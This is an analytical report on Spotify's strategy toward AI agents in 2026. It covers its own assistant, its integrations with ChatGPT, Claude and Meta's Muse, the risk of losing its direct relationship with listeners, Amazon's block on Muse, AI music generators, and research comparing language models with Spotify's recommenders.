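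Spotify's in-app assistant, "Talk to Spotify", arrived on 14 July, according to Android Authority's *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (2026). Users can ask it to choose music, save a track or add one to the queue. They can also ask questions about whatever is playing, such as what inspired an album or which other podcasts a guest has appeared on, two examples from Spotify's *Just Say the Word*. The Decoder's *Spotify bets Premium subscribers want to chat with their music player* expects simple questions to work but warns that harder ones could produce false answers that sound plausible.

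The assistant began as an English-only test for adult Premium users in the United States, Ireland and Sweden. ChatGPT users in far more countries could already ask for music from Spotify, so for most people the easiest way to use Spotify through conversation was in another company's product.

Muse followed in September. In October, Söderström combined the two lines of work. The service that people can talk to in Spotify's app would also answer their agents.

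### Why Spotify wants to be both an agent and a service for agents

Spotify has good reasons to build its own agent. A person who talks to Spotify in its own app gives it the whole request, sees what else it offers and has no other assistant to turn to. Spotify can also improve the app without permission from OpenAI or Meta, and it can reserve the best features for paying users. Spotify also goes beyond audio with Studio, which *Meet Studio* calls "an assistant built for Spotify". Studio can work in the background on a schedule, making a new playlist every week or monitoring particular artists.

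But people who use ChatGPT or Muse for other tasks may not want a separate assistant for music. Someone planning a dinner party with Claude has already described the guests, the food and the time, so adding "and some music" is easier than opening Spotify and starting again. Spotify can get that request only if it works inside Claude.

Running its own assistant and supplying music to other companies' assistants probably takes Spotify less work than it sounds. Software that can understand "make it more upbeat" from a listener can also understand it from Claude, and the same recommender can answer either way. Spotify also doesn't have to predict whether people will prefer to talk to a music service directly or use a single assistant for everything, because it can serve both.

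Each route can also help the other. The ChatGPT integration gives free users a reason to upgrade, since only Premium subscribers can have a playlist made for them in ChatGPT. Spotify can also learn what people want from how they use outside agents. Listeners were already making podcasts with their own agents when Spotify decided to offer this itself.

The two routes also compete. Every improvement to the ChatGPT integration gives people less reason to open Spotify's app, where the company can offer them new audiobooks or concert tickets. Spotify could reserve its best features for the app, but people used to asking ChatGPT might then settle for whatever ChatGPT could get them elsewhere. Spotify gains if outside agents bring it extra listening, but if they mostly take over requests people would have made in the app, it ends up with the same listening and less contact with listeners.

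## The case that agents could weaken Spotify

The main worry about Spotify's plan is that listeners could keep their accounts but lose their loyalty to Spotify. Someone who gets all their music by asking ChatGPT or Muse may stop caring which service supplies it. The assistant's owner could then charge Spotify for sending it listeners, or send them to another service.

### How a service loses its direct relationship

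Groceries are a simple example of the process. A shopper who used to open a supermarket's app starts asking an agent for pasta, tomatoes and washing powder. The shopper doesn't name a shop, so the agent picks one, perhaps on price and delivery time. After a few months the shopper no longer remembers which shop sent the last order and wouldn't notice if the agent switched to another. The company that runs the agent can then ask each supermarket what it would pay for the orders. The winning supermarket still has the shopper's address and card number, but it now has to pay for orders it used to get for free.

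The technology analyst Ben Thompson calls companies with this kind of power "aggregators". Stratechery's *Spotify, Netflix, and Aggregation* defines an aggregator as a company that deals with users directly, spends nothing extra to serve one more of them, and attracts new ones more cheaply as it grows. Some aggregators, such as Netflix, pay their suppliers but can bargain for better terms because they have so many users.

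Spotify doesn't quite fit the definition, since it owes royalties on what its users play, but it has gained similar power over record companies. Complete Music Update (2026), in an analysis of the February earnings call, argues that Universal Music could once tell Spotify what to do, but would now badly hurt itself by withdrawing its catalogue, because so much of the industry's revenue comes through Spotify. That power depends on Spotify having the listeners. If the assistants had them, Spotify would have to bargain with the assistants' owners as well as with the labels.

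Spotify has little margin to bargain with. Royalties and other direct costs take about $8 of a $12 monthly subscription, leaving about $4. If an assistant's owner charged 10% of the subscription price for each subscriber it sent, Spotify would lose $1.20 of that $4. If the charge were 30%, Spotify would lose $3.60.

For years, Apple took up to 30% of the price of subscriptions that people bought inside iPhone apps, while selling its own rival service, Apple Music. Spotify stopped selling Premium through its iPhone app and complained to the European Commission in 2019. In 2024, the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper ways to subscribe. Spotify grew throughout the dispute, so it can survive an unfriendly middleman. But Spotify could avoid Apple's fee by selling subscriptions on its own website, which would be harder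 if people used Spotify through agents and rarely visited its website or app.

Meta intends to earn transaction fees from Muse, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026). A fee on purchases wouldn't necessarily apply when Muse plays a song for an existing Spotify subscriber, but it might apply when Muse signs up a new one.

Söderström answers that Spotify's own systems handle the request and choose the music, so the agent only passes the request along. This protects Spotify as long as the agent keeps sending requests to Spotify.

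### How far this applies to music

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Muse link the music service they want, so the risk to Spotify is greatest among people who haven't linked one and people who would be equally happy with Apple Music.

There could be many of the latter. Jimmy Iovine, who co-founded Interscope Records and sold the headphone company Beats to Apple, said on David Senra's podcast that nothing sets the streaming services apart. "If one of them lowered their price the rest are toast," he said (quoted in Gouveia, 2026, *The Death of Spotify*). Gouveia compares streamed music to tap water and adds that Apple, Amazon and Google can accept thin profits from it because they earn their money elsewhere. Muir (2026) also complains that the main services all offer the same thing, in *The coming collapse of music streaming*.

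Iovine exaggerates. He also said that streaming services make no money, but Spotify reported an operating income of €715 million for the first quarter of 2026. And when Spotify raised its US price by a dollar in January, Norström told investors that churn was low and in line with expectations, though he gave no figure. If subscribers saw no difference between the services, the price rise should have driven more of them away. This is less reassuring about the future, because those subscribers would have had to find a cheaper service and switch to it themselves, and an agent could offer to do both for them.

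In Thompson and Sharp (2026), a weekly roundup from Stratechery, Thompson says he thinks AI will help Spotify. He notes that everyone knows Spotify, but each user's experience of it is unique, and he expects companies of this kind to be big winners from AI. On this view, it matters little that Apple Music has the same songs, because it doesn't have the Spotify that a listener has shaped over ten years. But Thompson wrote this in February, before Spotify had connected to Claude or Muse.

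A listener's playlists and listening history make Spotify harder to leave, but agents could weaken both ties. Few people would copy two hundred playlists to another service by hand, but this is a routine task for an agent. Spotify could still make the copying difficult, since it decides which tools an outside assistant gets. The listening history is better protected because Spotify doesn't give it to assistants. But European privacy law entitles people to a copy of their data, which they could then give to an agent, though the agent would still lack Spotify's recommender.

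Habit is Spotify's weakest protection against agents. Many people use Spotify because they are used to opening the app when they want music, and they could get used to asking an agent instead. A teenager who first hears music through an assistant won't have that habit, or the playlists and listening history that come with it. In *The music industry's personalisation paradox*, MIDiA Research reports that today's teenagers stream music the most and talk about it the least, and warns that future generations may not feel attached enough to music to pay for a subscription. MIDiA attributes this to individualised and often passive listening, which Spotify did much to create.

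Söderström gave a broader reply on the February call, when he brought up the fear that AI would let everyone make their own software. He recalled that people once expected everyone to have their own web page. Instead, a few big sites took most of the visitors. "In times of lower friction, things actually tend to aggregate, not disaggregate," he said, according to Complete Music Update. That is a good reason to doubt that thousands of small music apps will replace Spotify, but it doesn't show that Spotify is safe from ChatGPT or Gemini, which may well be among the few places where people gather.

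### Assistants whose owners also sell music

Google, Amazon and Apple each have an assistant and a music service that competes with Spotify. If Gemini sends a new listener to YouTube Music, Google gets the subscription. Amazon and Apple have the same reason to make Alexa favour Amazon Music and Siri favour Apple Music. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't run a competing music service, so they don't lose subscriptions when their users choose Spotify.

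Spotify has lived with this conflict for years on phones and smart speakers. As of 2025, people could use it with all three assistants, though not equally easily:

| Assistant | Owner's music service | Using Spotify instead, as of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon Music, the usual default | The user could make Spotify the default in the Alexa app |
| Google's assistants | YouTube Music | The user could make Spotify the default on Google's speakers, and link it to Gemini on a phone |
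| Siri | Apple Music | The user could ask for Spotify by name on an iPhone, but could not make it the default on Apple's HomePod speaker |

Apple and Spotify were both to blame for Spotify's limitations on the HomePod. Apple had let other music services connect to the speaker since 2020. Spotify prides itself on playing everywhere, but it hadn't added support, so owners had to send its music from a phone.

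All three companies have been replacing their older assistants with ones built on large language models, and they may change these settings in the process. A change would probably have little effect on existing Spotify subscribers. Someone who pays for Spotify but gets Amazon Music will notice the first time a playlist is missing and look for the setting. But a person with no music service may accept whatever starts playing and never compare it with Spotify. Spotify would then lose future subscribers, and the loss would take years to show.

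An owner can also favour its own service without changing the default, by giving it the best features. The Substack post *The Algorithm Ate the Playlist (And Nobody Asked What Comes Next)* (lukeybyatt, 2026) notes that YouTube Music launched playlists made with Gemini in February 2026, and that Amazon Music had released an AI playlist feature in September 2025. Google could let people refine a YouTube Music playlist in a long conversation with Gemini but offer Spotify users only play, pause and search. Spotify would still be "available" from Gemini, as Söderström wants, but anyone who liked talking to Gemini about music would have a reason to switch to YouTube Music.

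Spotify can reply that it has overcome this kind of favouritism before. Apple, Google and Amazon had the same incentives when they sold phones and speakers, yet Spotify became the larger service. That record is strong evidence in Spotify's favour, but most of those listeners chose Spotify themselves from a screen full of apps, and people who use an agent may no longer need to make that choice.

### Amazon's block on Muse

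On the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant from its store, no more than two weeks after Muse launched in the US. Bishop (2026) broke the story that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. People who had sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that began, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

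Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent didn't identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and save customers' login details. It also accused Muse of scraping account data. A spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part.

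Meta had already said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods, because they go into secure storage that lets Muse use them without reading them. If that is right, it answers Amazon's most alarming objection, the one about login details, but not the complaint that Muse arrived uninvited and unannounced.

On the Monday, Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, another AI company, accusing it of misleading a federal appeals court. Constantin notes that in both this dispute and the one over Muse, Amazon relied on its contract with customers rather than on hacking law. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

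Amazon's public reasons for blocking the Muse shopping bot don't mention advertising. Companies pay Amazon to place their products prominently in search results, and a customer whose agent does the searching may never see those placements. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's executives worry about losing this revenue, about the quality of the products Muse would pick, and about a weaker relationship with customers. Investors have the same worries about Spotify.

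The block didn't stop Muse from spreading. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by October, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that shopping was its top use. Meta found other partners, including Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify. According to Radar Digital, the fraud-prevention company Forter found that Muse placed 52% of AI agents' orders across its network of merchants in the week to 25 November. This figure covers only agents' orders at shops that use Forter, so it doesn't show how much trade Amazon lost.

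Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, played down the loss in October. He said few customers bought through outside agents, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". In November he said Amazon might let such agents in if they offered a "fair exchange of value". By 25 November, Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal, and search results and advertising were two of the main issues. They had still not settled a question that Bishop (2026) raised in *Amazon's fight with Meta* right after the block, which was how money would change hands when agents do the shopping.

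### Why Spotify chose differently

Spotify announced its partnership with Meta three days after Amazon's block began. It had much less to lose by letting Muse in.

Advertising supplies about a tenth of revenue at both Amazon and Spotify, but it matters far more to Amazon. Amazon's ads brought in $68.6 billion in 2025 and $78 billion in the year to September 2026. Showing an ad costs Amazon very little, whereas selling a toaster means buying, storing and delivering it, so ads probably supply a much larger share of its profit than of its revenue. Spotify's advertising revenue in the third quarter was €482 million on 499 million free users, or less than €1 each (Rijo, 2026, *Spotify's direct ad sales drop €53m as biddable channels drive 9% growth*). Nearly all of Spotify's profit comes from subscriptions.

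Agents also do less damage to Spotify's advertising, because free users still hear ads between songs. A Premium subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether a request comes from Muse or from Spotify's own search box.

Spotify sells something similar to Amazon's sponsored listings. In its Discovery Mode programme, labels and artists accept a lower royalty in return for more recommendations. Complete Music Update calls this "payola", an old word for bribing radio stations to play a record. If assistants picked the songs, Spotify would have fewer recommendations to sell. It therefore has a financial reason, as well as the quality of the playlists, to insist that its own systems choose the music.

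Amazon could also gain more than Spotify by refusing agents access. It has its own warehouses and delivery network, so some Muse users will go back to its site if Muse can't use it. Spotify lacks that advantage because its rivals have almost the same songs.

Even so, Spotify's policy and Amazon's are more alike than they look. Muse entered Amazon's store through the website, as a customer would, without an agreement, whereas it reaches Spotify through a partnership in which Spotify set limits on what the agent can do. Amazon complained that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without taking their shopping history into account. Spotify avoids the equivalent problem by handling the request itself. If Amazon and Meta reach a deal, it may well look like Spotify's.

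Spotify has also cut off outsiders when it thought its data was at risk. In November 2024 it ended developers' access to its recommendations, its audio analysis and the characteristics of its tracks. Complete Music Update writes that Spotify gave no warning and that the change destroyed months of work by independent developers. Many of them believed that Spotify wanted to stop AI companies from training competing models on the data. Spotify is willing to let agents play its music, but it withholds information that would help them choose music without Spotify's help.

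### AI music generators as rivals

The song generators Suno and Udio could take listening away from Spotify altogether. Rich Greenfield of the research firm LightShed Partners raised this on the February call, asking whether Spotify was "playing to win in AI". He described the pessimists' view that Udio, Suno, Klay and Stability would become streaming services as well as tools for making songs, and would take customers from Spotify while it moved too cautiously.

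Norström replied that Spotify was "a scaled service with a working business model", and the place where people put new songs, whatever tools they used to make them. He said that no rights holder opposed Spotify's vision, and that it wouldn't make deals that were bad for artists. This explains why musicians and labels would stay with Spotify. But Greenfield had asked about losing listeners, and Norström's answer gives much less reason to think they would stay.

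Söderström had come closer to an answer in his prepared remarks. He argued that wherever people make a song, "the cultural moment always happens on Spotify", because songs find their audience there. He also thinks more music makes good recommendations more valuable. He may be right about songs that their makers want others to hear. But someone who generates a song about their dog and plays it to their family doesn't need Spotify to find it an audience or recommend it.

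Spotify's other answer is to offer AI music itself. It plans a paid tool that lets subscribers make covers and remixes, such as a dance version of a folk song, using music by artists who have agreed to take part. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, gives a possible price of $4 to $5 a month on top of the subscription. The original artists would receive the royalties. Universal has signed a licence, but Sony and Warner were still negotiating in October, and today's stars have been harder to recruit than some veterans. Söderström says the tool can launch without all the major labels. The tool would give Spotify something Suno can't offer without similar licences, but its appeal depends heavily on which artists agree.

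Greenfield's scenario has become more plausible in one respect. Universal settled its copyright lawsuit against Udio in 2025, and the two companies announced a new interactive AI streaming service, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates 2025 roundup* (2025). A music generator with a major label's permission is a more serious competitor than one the label is suing. Citi also takes the possibility seriously in *AI May Turn Consumers From Passive Listeners to Content Creators* (2026), but it expects streaming services to embrace AI music and considers them better placed than record labels to buy the start-ups. Spotify could therefore end up owning one of the companies Greenfield named.

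Listeners haven't shown much enthusiasm for AI music so far. A survey by the research company Luminate found that net interest in the use of AI in making music fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% in November, with a notable decline among young people, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The French streaming service Deezer reported in January that it received more than 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about 39% of all uploads, but that up to 85% of the streams on those tracks were fraudulent. Söderström declined to give Spotify's own figure for AI uploads when Greenfield asked.

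These findings are less reassuring about background music, because someone who dislikes the idea of AI songs may still not notice one in a playlist for studying. Generators and agents could also hurt Spotify together here. Google has Gemini to take the request, YouTube Music to play the result, and Lyria 3, a model released in February 2026, to generate the music. If a user asks Gemini for two hours of quiet piano, Google could have Lyria make it and might owe no royalty on an existing recording. Complete Music Update points out that Spotify could likewise move from finding the right track to generating it. But Spotify would still need the user to ask it, directly or through an agent, whereas Google would already have the request.

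## Whether a general assistant can choose music as well as Spotify

An assistant that now passes requests to Spotify could start choosing the songs itself, and any service with the same catalogue could then play them. Söderström argues that the assistant would choose badly, because taste is a matter of opinion, not fact.

### The argument from workout music

On the February call, Söderström used workout music as an example. According to Complete Music Update's transcript, he said it usually means hip-hop to an American, electronic dance music to a European, and heavy metal or even death metal to many Scandinavians. But millions of Americans also work out to death metal, so knowing a listener's country isn't enough to choose the music. He concluded that a language model can't turn taste into a commodity the way it can the facts in Wikipedia, and that a company needs hundreds of millions of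 listeners all over the world "constantly telling you what it means for that specific person".

He is right that no single playlist suits everybody, but his example is weaker evidence for Spotify's advantage than he suggests. ChatGPT could state the same national averages, and it could ask an American whether they like death metal. It is harder to pick, from hundreds of millions of tracks, a death metal song that this runner has never heard and will want to keep. Spotify's advantage depends on how much data about other people's listening helps with that choice.

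### Recommending from other people's listening

The standard way to use such data is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar taste. Suppose a service has four listeners and five songs, and must choose between songs D and E for Anna, who has heard neither.

| Listener | Song A | Song B | Song C | Song D | Song E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
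| Anna | liked | liked | skipped | ? | ? |
| Ben | liked | liked | skipped | liked | skipped |
| Chloe | liked | skipped | skipped | liked | liked |
| David | skipped | skipped | liked | skipped | liked |

Ben agrees with Anna on all three songs she has heard, Chloe on two and David on none. If each person's opinion is weighted by the number of matches, song D gets three points from Ben and two from Chloe, while song E gets two from Chloe and none from David. The service therefore plays D, without needing any information about its genre, tempo or lyrics.

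Real recommenders use a table of listeners and tracks with millions of rows and columns, and most of the cells are empty. A common method gives each listener and track a list of numbers, like coordinates on a map, and adjusts the numbers until listeners are close to the tracks they play. Tracks that the same people enjoy end up near each other, even if a critic would put them in different genres.

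The method works poorly for a song released this morning, whose column is empty, and for a new user, whose row is empty. The table also has nothing that corresponds to a request in words, such as "something dreamy for a long drive".

### Recommending from text

A general language model has learned from reviews, interviews, forum threads and lists of favourite albums. It can therefore connect a phrase like "old classics for slow dancing" with songs that people have described that way, even for someone with no listening history. But few people write down that they skipped a song after twenty seconds, so the model has much less information about what listeners do than about what critics and fans say.

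A general assistant also has an awkward way of naming songs. *Text2Tracks* (Palumbo, Penha and colleagues, 2025), a Spotify research paper, explains that a language model writes out the artist and title piece by piece, and other software then has to find the matching recording. A title often reveals little about how a song sounds, and a long one takes more steps to write.

### Combining the two

Many newer systems use both kinds of knowledge. *Text2Playlist* (2025) describes one that Deezer has in operation. If a user asks for "music from the 90s for work", a language model turns the request into tags for the decade and a "Focus" mood, and the system retrieves tracks with those tags. The language model never has to name a song. Spotify's Prompted Playlist is another example, and Platformer's writer called it one of the company's best features in years.

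In a closer combination, developers train the language model to write track identifiers instead of titles. The first part of these identifiers, called semantic IDs, stands for a broad region of music and the later parts narrow it down, so similar tracks have similar IDs. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) gives every track three codes, each from a list of 32,000, which allows about 33 trillion combinations, so the catalogue can grow without new codes. TalkPlay, a research system, adds music codes to a language model's vocabulary so that the same model can write a sentence and recommend a track in it.

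Spotify's researchers have built something similar, called NEO, for podcasts and audiobooks. *A Unified Language Model for Large Scale Search, Recommendation, and Reasoning* (De Nadai, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) describes how it takes a person's recent listening as a series of codes, along with an instruction in English, and outputs codes, text or both. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team, reports on putting such a system to use.

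### What Spotify has published about its Large Taste Model

Spotify has said much less about the Large Taste Model, the one it describes to investors. According to Spotify's recap of its investor day, the model combines listeners' behaviour with licensed information about recordings, tools for creators and "cultural context", across music, podcasts and audiobooks. Spotify says it receives 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day. In AllMind AI's transcript of the second-quarter call, Norström called them "events our users generate".

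Spotify had 777 million monthly users at the time, so 3.4 trillion events a day comes to about 4,400 per user, even if all of them opened the app daily. Nobody plays thousands of songs a day, so most of these events must be much smaller than a play, perhaps taps, scrolls or records of how far a track has run. The figure shows that Spotify keeps enormous logs, but it is little evidence of how much can be learned from them about taste.

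Spotify has also reported early results. People saved 9% more songs from Autoplay, podcast discovery from the home screen improved by 9%, and listeners interacted nearly 20% more with the AI DJ's messages. These are worthwhile gains for a service of Spotify's size, but they presumably compare the model with Spotify's earlier software, and the recap includes no comparison with a general assistant.

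In *AI Product Management at Spotify*, a Spotify engineering article by Lindström, Vohra and Corona, Divita Vohra describes a related language model, "purpose-built for recommendations", that can refer to real items in the catalogue. Vohra doesn't call it the Large Taste Model, though it may well be part of that model. Several product teams use the language model, each with its own definition of a good recommendation. A team that wants people to discover new artists, for example, would judge a playlist differently from one that wants them to keep listening.

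Söderström emphasizes a newer kind of data most. He said in February that Spotify already had a "song-to-song" dataset and was now building one that connects language to songs, podcasts and books. When someone asks for workout music and then skips the hip-hop but saves the metal, Spotify learns what "workout music" means to that person. He said that nobody else was really building such a dataset, that it didn't exist anywhere else at this scale, and that it improved each time Spotify retrained its models.

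He may be right about the scale, but others are collecting the same kind of data. *Just Ask for Music* introduces more than 100,000 examples that link a written request to a track and to the user's long-term preferences. Kim and McAuley (2026) say in *Reddit2Deezer* that those examples come from Deezer's search logs. They also built a public dataset of about 190,000 exchanges in which Reddit users asked each other for music. OpenAI receives requests in words too, but it often can't tell whether the person finished the song.

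### What the experiments found

The closest research tests parts of this question, mostly with small or older language models. It doesn't compare the current ChatGPT or Claude with Spotify's live recommender.

*Text2Tracks* gives Söderström his best support. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small language model, Google's Flan-T5, to suggest tracks, using about 75,000 descriptive playlist titles, such as "chill lofi vibes to focus", as requests. They then tested it on 513 playlists by professional editors, and repeated the experiment with different ways of identifying a track. A higher score means that more of the first ten suggestions were in the editors' playlist.

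| How the model identified a track | Score |
|---|---|
| A random number | 0.140 |
| A code based on the titles of playlists containing it | 0.180 |
| Artist and song name | 0.182 |
| A code based on which tracks appear together in playlists | 0.270 |

The best version scored 48% higher than the one that wrote out names. The codes based on playlist titles did no better than names, so the improvement came from data about which songs people put together, not from using codes alone. But a small model that writes song titles is a poor substitute for ChatGPT, which has learned from far more text. The test also didn't involve anyone's personal history, the part of taste that Söderström stresses.

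NEO complicates this result. De Nadai and colleagues found that it performed about 26% worse when its codes for artists were based on playlist data rather than on how the artists' tracks sound. One possible reason is that NEO gets data on people's listening separately, in the request, so the codes don't need to include it.

NEO also beat Spotify's existing systems in tests on past data, though the tests didn't cover songs. The next podcast episode a person played was in NEO's first ten suggestions 58% more often, and the next audiobook 46% more often. NEO was built on a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, and results were 44% worse when the researchers started from a model with no prior language training. General knowledge of language clearly helped, and OpenAI's models have plenty of it, but a rival would also need Spotify's logs to repeat the result.

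Outside Spotify, *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional recommenders on data that included which CDs Amazon customers liked. Each model received up to 20 items a customer had liked and predicted whether the customer would like another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without special training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.505 and Llama 3 scored 0.514. The conventional systems did somewhat better, at 0.53 to 0.59. But after training on about 100,000 examples, a Mistral language model scored 0.675, the best result.

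This suggests that general assistants are limited more by their data than by their type of software. If OpenAI had comparable records of what people play, it could probably build a very good music recommender. Running it might be expensive, since the Mistral model took over seven seconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, about 5,800 times as long as the best conventional system. Some delay is acceptable when an assistant makes one playlist at a time, but Spotify has to make recommendations for hundreds of millions of people.

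Kim and McAuley found a similar benefit from training. They had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answer Reddit users' requests from a catalogue of 130,010 tracks and albums. In 2.39% of cases, at least one of its 20 suggestions matched something a Reddit user had recommended. Training the model on earlier conversations raised this to 17.67%. Both figures understate how useful the suggestions were, because an excellent song that no Reddit user mentioned counted as a miss. The training data came from a public forum, so a company without a streaming service could use the same method.

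Other tests suggest that language models do better on questions about music than on questions about its listeners. *SongSage* (2026) tested how well they understand playlists. DeepSeek-V3's first choice was right 15.7% of the time on music culture and 0.88% of the time on listener psychology. GPT-4o's was right 18.94% of the time on music culture. *MusiCRS* (Surana, Namburi and colleagues, 2025) used 477 Reddit conversations and found that models followed the dialogue well but had trouble connecting abstract musical ideas with actual sound.

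Teams in the ACM RecSys Challenge 2026, a research competition, had to recommend 20 tracks during a conversation and explain their choice. *Two Views, One Voice* (Yoo and Yoo, 2026) describes an entry that combined an ordinary catalogue search with a specially trained language model and took third place in the industry track. Kim and McAuley list the competition's TalkPlay conversations as synthetic, written by an AI model from old listening records, so success in the competition may not carry over to real listeners.

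Garg, Jain and Fazekas (2026) finished only 37th with the system described in *Multi-Modal Semantic Expansion with Constrained LLM Reranking for Conversational Music Recommendation*. They used software to find the best balance between nine sources of evidence, and it gave by far the most weight to the listener's own pattern of behaviour and to any artist named in the conversation, and almost none to lyrics. They also tried having GPT-4.1 identify the right artist and adjust the ranking. This helped slightly when they limited it to nine conversations in which that artist was poorly represented, but when they applied it to 54, the quality of the ranking fell by 18.9%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 disturbed lists that were already good. The test had only 80 conversations, so the result suggests that careless use of a language model can make recommendations worse, but it doesn't measure how well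 one can do.

Some of these results would probably be different with newer models. The assistants people use now are much larger than Qwen3.5-2B and much more capable than GPT-3.5, and they can search the web before they answer. They should know more songs and follow complicated requests better. They are less likely to have closed the gap in matching personal taste, because they still have no access to Spotify's records of which songs each listener skipped.

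### Invented songs, famous artists and new listeners

Language models sometimes recommend things that don't exist. *EchoTrace* (2026), which covers recommenders in general, reports that 4% to 13% of the items in one system's lists were invented. This is now a small problem for an assistant connected to a music service, since a search for an invented song finds nothing and the assistant can pick another. NEO wrote valid codes 98% of the time unaided, and a simple restriction on its output prevents the remaining errors.

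Wrong versions of real songs are harder to prevent. When Kim and McAuley matched artists and titles to Deezer's catalogue, two people who checked a sample judged about 94% of the matches correct. Most of the errors were different versions of the right song, such as remixes and remasters. A listener who asks for a studio recording and gets a remix may be more irritated than if the song were missing.

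Both approaches are biased towards popular artists, because people write more about famous musicians and also play them more. *EchoTrace* found that two systems that used language models to prepare data, but not to pick items, consistently increased this bias. The system that invented items kept it level or slightly reduced it, possibly because the invented items made its lists look more varied. Sometimes, though, listeners want popular songs. When asked for "Christmas Hits", *Text2Tracks* reliably found the best-known ones, while the search methods it was compared with returned suitable but less familiar songs.

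New listeners are the best opportunity for a general assistant. In the final test of the RecSys Challenge, Garg and colleagues had no user identity for roughly 42 of the 80 conversations, so they couldn't use the personal listening pattern, which had mattered a lot elsewhere. For people with no history, their system searched for tracks that matched the words of the request, then for similar tracks. Spotify has the same difficulty with a teenager who has just opened an account. If that teenager has talked to ChatGPT for a year, ChatGPT may well start with more information about them than Spotify does.

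### If the listener gives the agent their history

Spotify doesn't give listening histories to its partners, but users can request their own and share them with an assistant. The assistant might need only a little of that data. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025), 64 Deezer employees judged written descriptions of their musical taste. Three language models, Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the descriptions, basing each on just 15 of the person's most-played tracks. The participants also rated descriptions of other people, without being told which were their own.

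Participants rated the descriptions higher when they were based on their own listening. It made no significant difference whether the 15 tracks came from the past month or the past year. This weakens the argument that Spotify's long record of people's listening protects it, at least against an assistant that only needs a rough picture of someone's taste. The descriptions worked less well for people with wide-ranging taste, who are harder to sum up in 15 songs, and for those who listened to a lot of rap.

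However, people may recognise a description of their taste and still not enjoy the next song the assistant picks. In the example of the four listeners, an export gives the assistant Anna's row of the table but not Ben's or Chloe's, which led the service to song D. The assistant would have to rely on what people have written about similar music. That may be enough for a fan of a much-discussed band, but it is likely to work less well for obscure music, or for connections between songs that listeners make without writing about them.

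The company that runs an assistant could get other listeners' data if enough people shared exports of their listening histories and agreed to let the company learn from them. Söderström says hundreds of millions of listeners are needed, but he offers no evidence that ten million would be too few. Deezer runs a recommender with far fewer users than Spotify has. The exports would go out of date, so people would have to keep supplying new ones or let the assistant record what they play.

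Conversation can replace some listening data. When a listener skips a song, Spotify learns that something was wrong, but a listener who tells ChatGPT "too slow, and I'm sick of this singer" explains what it was. Spotify gets such explanations too, when people talk to its own assistant. But most listeners won't explain themselves often, and skipping takes no effort, so a service that records skips will learn more from the many hours when listeners say nothing.

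Google is a more serious rival to Spotify in choosing music than OpenAI or Anthropic because it has both Gemini and YouTube Music. If it combines what people tell Gemini with what they and millions of others play and skip on YouTube Music, it can build the same language-to-music data that Söderström considers unique to Spotify.

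## What use and revenue figures show so far

Söderström told investors that agents were already helping Spotify and cited "really good adoption", but the accounts by Yildirim and EconoTimes give no figure for it. Spotify has given figures for the use of its own AI features and detailed financial results, but these relate only indirectly to outside agents.

### Use through outside assistants

The number of adopters depends on what Spotify counts. Someone who linked Spotify to ChatGPT last year, asked for one playlist and never did it again is an adopter if Spotify counts linked accounts, but not if it counts people who made a request this month. Hours of listening would be more informative than either count, but even a large number wouldn't show that agents help, because some of those hours would only replace listening in Spotify's app. Spotify would need to find that people listen more, or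 cancel less often, because they have linked an account. It should be able to study this, since a request from a linked account identifies the user.

About 10 million people had set up Muse by October. If all of them had linked Spotify, they would have made up little more than 1% of Spotify's monthly users. The real share is probably much smaller, since people use Muse most for shopping. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users and has had its Spotify integration for a year longer, so if many people have linked Spotify to an AI assistant, most of them probably linked it to ChatGPT.

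### Use of Spotify's own AI features

Far more is known about the features in Spotify's app. In February, according to Complete Music Update's transcript, Söderström said that about 90 million subscribers had used AI DJ for more than 4 billion hours. Spotify had about 290 million subscribers at the time, so nearly a third had at least tried it. They had averaged about 44 hours each since the feature appeared in 2023, or about 17 minutes a week over three years, though many must have started later.

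In August, Norström said that roughly a quarter of active users used "AI-powered experiences like DJ", according to AllMind AI's transcript. With 777 million monthly users, that would be more than 190 million people. The February and August figures can't show how fast use is growing, because the February figure counts subscribers who had ever tried one feature, while the August figure includes free users and covers a group of features that Norström didn't list.

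Norström also said that around 14 million of the first 100 million people to get Prompted Playlist were already using it. That is a respectable start for a feature that requires people to write a description before they hear anything, but most of those who got it hadn't started using it, even though it was in an app they already had.

Norström called the early improvements in retention (how many users stay with Spotify) "promising" but gave no figure. Söderström had said in February that Prompted Playlist was popular with "power users", who would probably have stayed anyway. Spotify may well have allowed for this by comparing people who were offered the feature with similar people who weren't, but Norström didn't explain how the company measured the improvement.

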